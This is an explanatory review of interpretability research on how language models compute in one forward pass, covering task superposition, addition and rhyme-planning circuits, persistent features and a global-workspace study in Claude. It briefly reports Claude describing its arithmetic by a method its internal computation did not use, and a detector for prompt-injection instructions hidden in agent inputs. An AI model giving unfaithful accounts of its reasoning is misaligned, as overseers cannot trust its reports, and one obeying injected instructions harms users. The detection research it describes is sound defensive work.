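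This also makes the match less surprising, because linear attention can only add up products of its inputs, which is what a gradient step on this problem requires. With more layers, trained networks do better than plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that they improve from layer to layer as quickly as methods that also use the curvature of the error. Transformers can also implement other algorithms. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs one that approximates the least-squares answer directly, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) does the same for attention that can only look backwards, as in a language model. So even in toy models, gradient descent is one possible algorithm, which fits the simplest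 case.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. A gradient step changes a linear layer by a sum of rank-one matrices, each combining an error with an input, and $M$ is also a sum of rank-one matrices. They therefore described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and found that on real tasks its effects resembled those of actual fine-tuning in several ways.

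The shared form is weak evidence, though. In a gradient step, the errors come from comparing the model's predictions with the right answers. In attention, the value matrix computes the values from the tokens, and they need not be errors. Unlike standard attention, the corrected update by Schlag and colleagues stores the difference between the new value and the old one, which makes it a true gradient step on the squared error of $M_{t-1}k_t$.

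Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raise further objections. The toy networks were trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability while being trained to predict text. The weights constructed by hand also have properties that the weights of real language models lack. Finally, rearranging the examples can change a language model's answers, but it doesn't change the result of a gradient step on all the examples at once, because that step is a sum over the examples.

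Shen and colleagues also found that, in LLaMA-7B, learning from the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from training on the same examples. These results are evidence against the idea that the model learns from the prompt by ordinary gradient descent. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that the forward pass carries out some learning algorithm, since a more complicated algorithm could depend on the order of the examples and change the probabilities differently. The broader idea is much harder to test because it leaves the algorithm unspecified.

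## Can one forward pass carry out several tasks at once?

The worked examples in a prompt usually all demonstrate the same task, but they can also mix tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of several tasks in random order in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, the first systematic study of mixed prompts. The models assigned substantial probability to the answers of more than one task, which the researchers called task superposition. Task superposition is visible in a model's output, unlike feature superposition, which concerns how the model stores information internally.

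### Prompts that mix tasks

One prompt contained lines such as "11 + 26 → 37", "33 + 13 → quarante-six" and "30 + 25 → fifty-five", and ended with "91 + 83 →". The examples leave open whether to write 174 in digits, English, French or Spanish. Llama-3 70B gave these four answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22, respectively, leaving 0.02 for everything else.

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, all now old models, on four sets of tasks. They used 100 prompts per set, each with 20 examples of every task in the set.

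| Input | Tasks in the mix | How the models divided the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Add them and answer in digits, English, French or Spanish | Llama favoured digits, Qwen favoured English, and GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| A country | Name its capital, name its continent, or capitalise its name | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| Two numbers joined by "@" | Copy the first, copy the second, or add them | Nearly all of it went to the three correct answers |
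| A word | Give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case | Almost none went to the last letter, and a lot went to wrong answers |

In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to at least two tasks. But the models rarely split the probability evenly, although the prompts contained equal numbers of examples of each task.

An answer such as "cent soixante-quatorze" takes several tokens, so Xiong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of its tokens over successive forward passes. The first pass must already have split its output, because the product can't exceed the probability of the first token. But to predict "cent", the model only has to narrow the sum to between 100 and 199. It can compute the rest in later passes, so this result doesn't show that a single pass computed the whole sum in four forms.

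The researchers describe the output as a mixture:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Suppose the input is "France", and the model gives a weight of 0.6 to naming the capital and 0.4 to naming the continent. Suppose also that it would answer "Paris" with 90% probability if asked only for capitals, and "Europe" with 95% probability if asked only for continents. The mixture then gives "Paris" a probability of 54% (0.6 × 0.90) and "Europe" 38% (0.4 × 0.95). Xiong and colleagues call the formula an over-simplification. The formula also describes only the output, so it could hold whether or not the model computes the two answers separately.

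To test whether a model must see mixed prompts in training to carry out several tasks at once, the researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with about 86 million parameters from scratch. Each input was a string of eight characters, and each task was to return the character at one position. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth positions, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers varied the proportion of examples, the probabilities followed it. A model trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 behaved similarly when a prompt mixed examples of adding 2 and adding 6.

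An output that follows the proportions of the tasks in the prompt looks more like an average over the examples than an inference of one task for the whole prompt. With 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other, a model that inferred a single task and allowed for one example in a hundred being a mistake would favour the more common task by at least $99^4$, or about 96 million, to one. It would give the other answer almost no probability.

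Such an average doesn't require two separate computations, at least for retrieving characters. A single attention head could put half its attention on the second character and half on the sixth. Its output would then be the average of the two values, which could raise both logits equally.

Xiong and colleagues also proved that a transformer can perform the tasks with parallel parts. Their construction has seven layers, with one attention head per layer for each task, and works roughly like this:

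1. For every example in the prompt, the parts for each task compute the answer that their task would give and compare it with the answer shown.
2. ReLU functions turn each comparison into a 1 if the answers match and a 0 if they don't.
3. The model averages these numbers for each task and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers to the new question.

If a prompt contains the examples 10 → 12, 20 → 26, 30 → 32 and 40 → 42, adding 2 matches three of them and adding 6 matches one. The two tasks therefore get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the next input is 50 and each possible answer has its own entry in the output, 52 gets 0.75 and 56 gets 0.25. The proof shows that suitable model parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

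In the Qwen-1.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally handled more tasks at once. The researchers gave each model prompts that mixed examples of six operations on a number, such as doubling and squaring it, and counted how many of the six correct answers were among its six most likely outputs. In larger models, the probabilities of these answers also came closer to the proportions of the operations in the prompt.

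The split rarely lasts beyond the first token of a reply. For example, once the software picks "cent", the text no longer fits an answer in English or digits, and the model continues in French. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse.

### Two computations or one undecided one?

When a model assigns probability to two answers, it could be running two computations side by side or one computation that leaves open which task to do. Xiong and colleagues looked for an internal explanation using task vectors from Llama-3 8B.

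On mixed prompts, the task vector lay between the vectors for the individual tasks. With an equal mix of three tasks, it was near the centre of their three vectors, and with a mix of two, it was roughly on the line between them. These positions are from a two-dimensional projection that an algorithm chose to separate the tasks, so the full vectors may differ in other ways.

The researchers then blended two task vectors themselves,

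$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda)V_2,$$

and inserted the result into prompts with no examples. The model again gave probability to both answers. But irrelevant answers received more probability than they did with mixed prompts, and the split followed $\lambda$ less closely. When the blend combined translation into German with translation into Italian, irrelevant answers had a large share in total, although the two translations were usually still the most likely outputs. Blending vectors is therefore enough to produce task superposition, but Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain what happens with mixed prompts.

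A vector halfway between two others is a single state, so these results fit one ambiguous instruction at least as well as two separate ones. Later layers might still use that instruction to look up both answers in parallel. Testing this would require intervening on the components for each task while the model processes a mixed prompt.

Suppose the input is "France" and the logits of "Paris" and "Europe" are both 5. If separate parts of the model retrieve the two answers, removing the parts that retrieve capitals might lower "Paris" to 2 and leave "Europe" at 5. If a shared computation produces both answers, damaging it should tend to change both logits. The experimenter has to compare logits rather than probabilities, because if only the "Paris" logit falls, the probability of "Europe" rises from 50% to 95% even though the computation behind it hasn't changed.

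If a model looks up France's capital and continent separately in one forward pass, replacing the result of the capital lookup with the one from a prompt about Japan should change "Paris" to "Tokyo" and leave "Europe" unchanged. This would be stronger evidence than reading both answers from the activations with a classifier, since the output may not depend on information that a classifier can read.

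The closest recent work is *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It projects the outputs of attention heads onto the vocabulary and finds heads that name the task, producing words like "cities" on questions about capitals and "opposite" on questions about antonyms. Other heads retrieve the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's task-naming heads were common to prompts that describe the task and prompts that only give examples.

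Yang and colleagues attribute some of the model's mistakes to competing tasks. If the examples are ambiguous, a prompt meant to elicit a product's maker can also activate heads for naming the product's country, which weakens the signal for the intended task. On failed prompts, the researchers replaced the outputs of the intended task's heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers.

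These results suggest that one pass can contain signals for two tasks. But the repair shows only that the intended task's heads affect the answer, not that the model retrieved answers for both tasks separately. Tasks can also share a head. One head in layer 16 produces words for cities in questions about capitals and words for companies in questions about manufacturers, so removing it could damage both.

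### Feeding a model a blend of words

Related research puts the mixture into the input. A method called Soft Thinking gives the model an average of token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, as its next input instead of one chosen token. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports on nearly a million such steps. The model's predictions were almost the same as if the input had been the most probable token alone, and often completely different from those the second most probable token would have produced.

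Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition*, found much the same in QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Replacing a blended token with its most probable word hardly changed the activations. The average cosine similarity between the activations with and without the replacement was 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

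However, most of these inputs were only slightly blended. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 95.5% to 4.5% split between two words, whereas an even split has 0.69. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases where two options are equally likely.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied Coconut, a method that feeds the model's last hidden state back as its next input instead of having it write out reasoning steps. They used Coconut to fine-tune four pretrained models on a logic puzzle. Removing these hidden-state steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models had found the answer without them. By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch scored 94.5% with the steps and 13.8% without them. Models trained from scratch also showed signs of encoding the correct next step together with the alternatives.

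A transformer can apparently learn to represent several candidates at once, but ordinary pretraining seems to push it towards a single token. This is consistent with the results on mixed prompts, where the examples are ordinary text and only the output is divided among candidates.

### Adding 36 and 59

The strongest evidence of parallel work in one pass comes from a single task. Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It has three main paths: one finds the last digit, and the other two estimate the size of the sum with low and moderate precision. With only the low-precision and last-digit paths, the calculation goes like this:

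1. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" promote the answer 95.

The estimate can be rough because only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. The two numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away.

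The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them as an intermediate step because no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before its nonlinearity, a feature adds a contribution from each number, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is positive for both sums that equal 5, it must also be positive for at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6.

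To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features in Claude. Reversing the features for a final 6 or for a final 9 suppressed the last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the low-precision features suppressed the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. The two processes therefore show a double dissociation, even though they run on the same prompt in the same forward pass.

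The changes in Claude's answer mostly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature evidently performs the same function in a different context, which is one of the tests for a module.

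The three addition paths are parts of one task because they all contribute to the same answer. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is more relevant to prompts that mix tasks. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that they could change the operation, the word or the output language independently. For example, swapping antonym features for synonym features produced a synonym in the right language, although the new features had to be about six times as strong as normal. If addition works the same way, then adding in digits, English, French and Spanish may be one calculation whose output format has not yet been set, rather than four calculations.

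### Simulated characters

Xiong and colleagues say their findings support a view of language models as a "superposition of simulators". They cite the essay *Simulators* by the pseudonymous Janus (2022) and *Role Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), among others. In this vocabulary, the model is a simulator, and the characters it can produce in text are simulacra. A prompt rarely determines a single simulacrum. For instance, the start of a dialogue might fit either an honest adviser or a con artist, and the model's predictions reflect both possibilities until the text rules one out.

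The mixture formula expresses this view if we replace "task" with "character". It also leaves the same question open, because the model could produce a mixed prediction from a weighted guess about who is speaking, without working out what each character wants and plans.

Some people make the stronger claim that a model contains several agents with different goals, that some of these agents predict the decisions of others, and that the most agentic one determines the outcome. Critics reply that this claim needs mechanistic evidence. If several agents are planning, different circuits should work out different plans within the same forward passes. The circuits could share neurons, but changing one agent's goal should change its plan and leave the others' plans mostly intact.

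There is good evidence that a language model can represent alternative plans for a line of verse at the same time. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model worded the line differently so that it led to "habit". But both words were candidates for the same rhyme, so this gives little support to the idea that a model contains agents with goals of their own.

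### Debates in written reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) reported debate-like behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. They compared this reasoning with text from similar models without that training on 8,262 problems, using another language model as a judge. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include questions that the model then answered itself, and 21.3 points more likely to include a shift in perspective.

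The judge also divided each text among different "perspectives", and in one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker. To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But those debates had several speakers to begin with, so this check can't show that a model's reasoning comes from more than one source.

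In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers also strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". This made the model's reasoning more conversational and raised its accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features helped much less. Strengthening the surprise feature also caused the model to activate a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

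This is causal evidence that the feature improves reasoning, perhaps partly by changing the style. It isn't evidence of several agents in one forward pass, because the researchers counted features over whole texts, and each new token requires another pass. A model that wrote in one voice at a time could activate as many features in total. Kim and colleagues themselves define a society of thought as a kind of text generation.

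A model's written account of its reasoning can also differ from its internal computation. After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the attribution graph for the answer contained the same parallel estimate and last-digit paths as before. A written debate could likewise come from a computation with no separate debaters.

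## How long does an active part stay active?

A part of a language model can stay active across layers within a single forward pass, or across tokens in the text. When the model writes a reply, each new token takes another pass. A feature might last through twenty layers at one token and be absent at the next, or it might appear in the same few layers at every token of a paragraph.

### What carries over

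Within a forward pass, a layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, although its share of the stream usually shrinks as other layers add their outputs. At the next token, the stream starts again from that token's embedding, and only the stored keys and values and the text itself remain from earlier positions. Each layer computes its keys and values from the stream as it enters that layer, so attention can carry a result that first appears in the output of layer 30 to later tokens only in layer 31 and above. Generated text can carry information to every layer, because the chosen token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. It carries much less, though, because one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most 16 bits of information.

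A feature's activity and its influence can last for different lengths of time. If a feature is active on a hundred tokens in a row, the model has computed it afresh or copied it from an earlier position at each one. A feature active on only one token can still affect a much later word if attention heads read the keys and values stored at that token.

### Stages through the layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that transformers process text in four stages. The paper studies GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

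| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Early heads attend most to the previous few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | Classifiers can read more properties from the activations, but there is little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the middle layers |
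| Residual sharpening | Remove poor candidates and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

A model may receive "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian". In the earliest stage, it combines these pieces, which it has to do before it can use the word's meaning. In Pythia-2.8B, Lad and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to the last one. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some of this process is visible in the weights without running the model.

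Lad and colleagues studied the later stages by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first half of the model, these predictions hardly moved towards the final prediction. Neurons that promote particular tokens were most common about 85% of the way through.

The researchers also deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones. Models generally retained 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so adjacent middle layers can apparently do much of their work in either order, without the second needing the finished output of the first.

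These results are averages over many tokens. A prompt like the one about Dallas, where the model must find the state before its capital, may depend more on the order. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once.

### A boundary between memory and abstraction?

*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) claimed a much sharper division. It assigned layers 0–10 and 24–34 of Qwen3-8B to memory and layers 11–23 to abstraction, with a "clear boundary" between the two.

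Their method records the size of each attention head's output at every token the model generates while it solves mathematics problems. It then measures how well the outputs of two heads at one token predict their outputs at the next. The method builds on a way of dividing up the information that two sources give about a target:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Unq}_1+\mathrm{Unq}_2+\mathrm{Syn}.$$

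Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are separate coin tosses and $Y$ records whether they match. Neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so they give one bit of synergy. If both sources were copies of $Y$, they would give one bit of redundancy. Zhang and colleagues call a head "abstract" if more synergy than redundancy persists from one token to the next, and a "memory" head if more redundancy persists.

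"Memory" here has little to do with recalling facts, and the abstraction score doesn't directly test for abstract reasoning. Measuring the size of a head's output also leaves out its direction, which researchers usually use to identify features. The scores do seem to identify important heads, because removing the most abstract heads damaged performance far more than removing memory heads or random ones. But across the layers, the scores follow an inverted U, which looks more like a gradual rise and fall than a boundary.

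The division also varied with the task. The two kinds of head were mixed on an easy set of science questions but formed separate clusters on a harder set. The weights were the same both times, so any specialisation must lie in how the model uses its heads on a given problem.

Training also affects how early a model settles on a prediction. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) compared two small models with the same unusual six-layer design, one trained to predict the next token from every layer and the other only from the last. By layer 1, 26% of predictions had settled in the first model, compared with 5% in the second. An ordinary model may therefore settle on a prediction when it does partly because its training scores only the final layer.

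### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming verse is a good test of the position clock because the end of one line constrains a word the model writes only at the end of the next. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

In the attribution graph, features at "it" represented the rhyming sound and activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and, through features for comparisons, to "like". So the planned word seems to have affected the wording that led up to it.

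Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green", one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" features to 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

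The features for the candidate words were active only at the line break, but they influenced the whole next line. They could affect later words only through the stored keys and values and the words already written. For example, once the model has written "like a starving", those words make an animal more likely to come next.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their transcoder missed some of the features.

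### Rhymes in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. Qwen-3 14B met both conditions over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made the model more likely to write "an" instead of "a".

Qwen-3 wrote couplets differently from Claude. The larger Qwen-3 models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were active. Similar features then became active in the second line and stayed active until the model wrote the rhyme, after which other features ended the line.

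Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. With those features changed, the models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme when continuing from the wording they had written under the intervention than when continuing from their original wording. The features therefore affected the rhyme but did not reliably lead the models to word the line to suit it.

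*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the test of where steering works on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked just before the rhyming word and had no effect at the line break. Random features also had their largest effects just before the rhyming word, so this position may simply have the most direct route to the output.

When the models had the whole line to write, adding a word's feature at the line break usually made that word come first. It did so in 703 of 720 samples in one set, and the rhyme was unaffected. Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. A final test avoided this by replacing the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with the stream from a poem that used a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.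 Because these models are much smaller, Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation.

### Following a rhyme from layer to layer

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained classifiers on the residual stream, at different layers and token positions, to predict the rhyming word in a couplet's second line. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models, the classifiers did well at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word. On ordinary text, classifiers that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

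They then used activation patching to find out where the models used this information. They replaced the stream at one layer and position at a time with the stream from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line often switched the rhyme in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth, and switched the rhyme 63% of the time at layer 33. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

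Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 were mainly responsible for moving the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, but patching all five to carry the other rhyme switched the rhyme 57% of the time.

In every other model that Ma and Rui tested, patching the line break had almost no effect, even when a classifier could detect the rhyme there. The output still depended on the last word of the first line. Finding a feature at a layer or token is therefore poor evidence that it affects the output from there.

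### Fast and slow features

A rhyme lasts for a line, but a document's subject may last for pages. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal for a feature remains after the feature becomes active. Let $p(\tau)$ be the average extent of the residual stream along the feature's direction $\tau$ tokens after activation, and $\bar p$ the average over all tokens. The share of the signal that remains is

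$$R(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)-\bar p}{p(0)-\bar p}.$$

If the value is usually 1, rises to 5 when the feature is active, and is still 3 ten tokens later, then half of the rise remains and $R(10)=0.5$. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the signal faded at very different rates for different features. It faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in text that combined sentences from unrelated documents, so some of the persistence depends on the wider context.

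Luo and colleagues then trained autoencoders that learn a duration for each feature. Each feature has a running state

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is its activation at the current token and $\lambda$ determines how much of the old state remains. If the feature receives no new activation, its state halves in one token when $\lambda=0.5$, in about 69 when $\lambda=0.99$, and in about 693 at the maximum of 0.999. Most features turned out to be fast, with a small tail of slow ones. Fast features were more often active on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The states of the slowest features also tracked the subject of a text.

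*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test on records of AI agents that had read malicious instructions hidden in other material. The researchers ran these records through Gemma-2-2B and trained a classifier to detect the instructions from features at the end of the passage containing them. When they applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later, its accuracy fell towards chance with fast features but fell less with slow ones.

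The autoencoder has a memory of its own, so the model may not have held the signal for all 350 tokens. At $\lambda=0.999$, a state keeps 70% of its strength after 350 tokens even if the model has dropped the information. Luo and colleagues suspect that both this memory and renewed activity in the model contribute. $R(\tau)$ avoids this problem because it uses only the model's own activations, but it can't distinguish a feature the model copies forward from one it recomputes because the subject hasn't changed.

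*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides features into high-level and low-level groups in advance and trains the high-level ones to be similar on neighbouring tokens. When Luo and colleagues measured how long the features in such a model stayed active, they found no clear difference between the two groups.

### Beginnings and ends

None of these experiments locates both the start and the end of a complete sub-process. Most show a component or feature whose influence rises and falls, sometimes fairly sharply.

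The transfer in Gemma-3-27B comes closest, with an identifiable input, a small group of heads that act within a few layers, and an output at the line break that affects the rhyme. But the transfer is only one step in writing the couplet, and the experiments don't show when the model stops using the result. The Qwen-3 rhyming circuit has a plausible start and finish when measured by token position, since its features become active near the end of the line and stay active until the rhyme. That account depends on features the researchers grouped by hand, in couplets the model had completed successfully.

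To find when a rhyme plan stops being active, an experimenter could replace the keys and values stored at the line break, and vary how much of the second line the model has written before the replacement. If the plan ends with the rhyme, replacing them before that word should change it, and replacing them afterwards should not affect the rest of the poem.

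## How do the parts pass information to one another?

A part of the model can use an earlier part's output only if it reads the residual stream along the directions the earlier part wrote to.

### Links through the residual stream

The residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while an attention head often works with only 64 or 128. A head therefore writes to a subspace, a limited set of directions, and a later head reads from its own subspace. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write to completely separate subspaces and not interact, even though they share the stream.

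Suppose a stream has three dimensions and a head writes along (1, 0, 0). If a later part reads along (0.8, 0.6, 0), the link between them has strength 0.8, the dot product of the two directions. If the head writes a value of 5, the later part receives 4. A part that reads along (0, 0, 1) receives nothing from the head.

Real parts read and write along many directions at once, so the link is a matrix:

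$$W_{\text{link}} = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}},$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ contains the earlier part's output weights and $W_{\text{in}}$ the later part's input weights. Each entry is a dot product like the one above. Large matrices give a large product even if their directions match poorly, so a fair comparison between links has to allow for their sizes. An earlier head has three possible links to a later one, through the later head's queries, keys and values. An induction head, for example, depends on a link from the previous-token head to its keys.

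These links exist in the weights whether or not the model uses them. On a given prompt, the earlier head may write nothing along the shared directions, or a layer in between may cancel what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read. A link can also be an accident of superposition, like the interference weights in the tiny transformer described earlier. Researchers have to change the information passing through the stream to find out whether a link matters.

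### Changing France to China

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used one direction in the residual stream for the word "France" and another for "China". On prompts about France, they swapped the activation's components along these two directions at every token position in a band of middle layers, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the directions were perpendicular and the activation extended 5 units along "France" and 1 along "China", it would extend 1 unit along "France" and 5 along "China" after the swap.

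The same edit made the model give China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. The steps that retrieve these three facts therefore seem to read the country from the same place in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace which heads or neurons wrote and read this information, so the experiment tests whether the steps share a channel, not whether two known parts are linked.

They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The model's top answer changed to match the new word in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It tended to fail when the original word's direction was only weakly active, which could mean the model stores that concept along a different direction.

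### The global workspace theory

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for a counterpart to the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. In this theory, which goes back to Bernard Baars, the brain has many specialised processes for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that sends it to all of them. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time.

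For example, a driver who notices a road sign can read it aloud, change lanes or ask a passenger about it. The driver makes small steering corrections without any of this.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the version of the theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. It adds a sharp threshold for entry, called ignition. A strong enough stimulus makes brain activity suddenly increase and spread, while the response to a weaker one stays local and dies away.

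### Finding the J-space

To look for a workspace in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues started from one of its supposed properties, that a person can report what is in it. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later in the text. They first calculated, for each layer $\ell$,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

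The fraction is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a tiny change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final layer at position $t'$. The average is over all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per token, called a J-lens vector.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. If a small push along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero. A direction gets a high score for "spider" only if it promotes the word fairly consistently. Lad and colleagues used the same calculation without $J_\ell$ to read the middle layers.

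There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so unrestricted combinations of them could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space is a set of patterns within the residual stream and has no neurons of its own.

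### Layers, capacity and broadcast

The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Lens readings were mostly meaningless before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the same concept often stayed at the top of the readings over several tokens, and in the last few layers the readings switched to the next token. The meaningless early readings could be a failure of the lens, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't use it. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at a certain proportion, which is at least similar to ignition.

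The J-space is also limited in capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. These vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens could detect only about six of them at once across the whole band of layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the model read a list of 80 animals, the lens soon detected nearly all of them, including those the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category. A few words after the list changed to a new category, the old one was gone.

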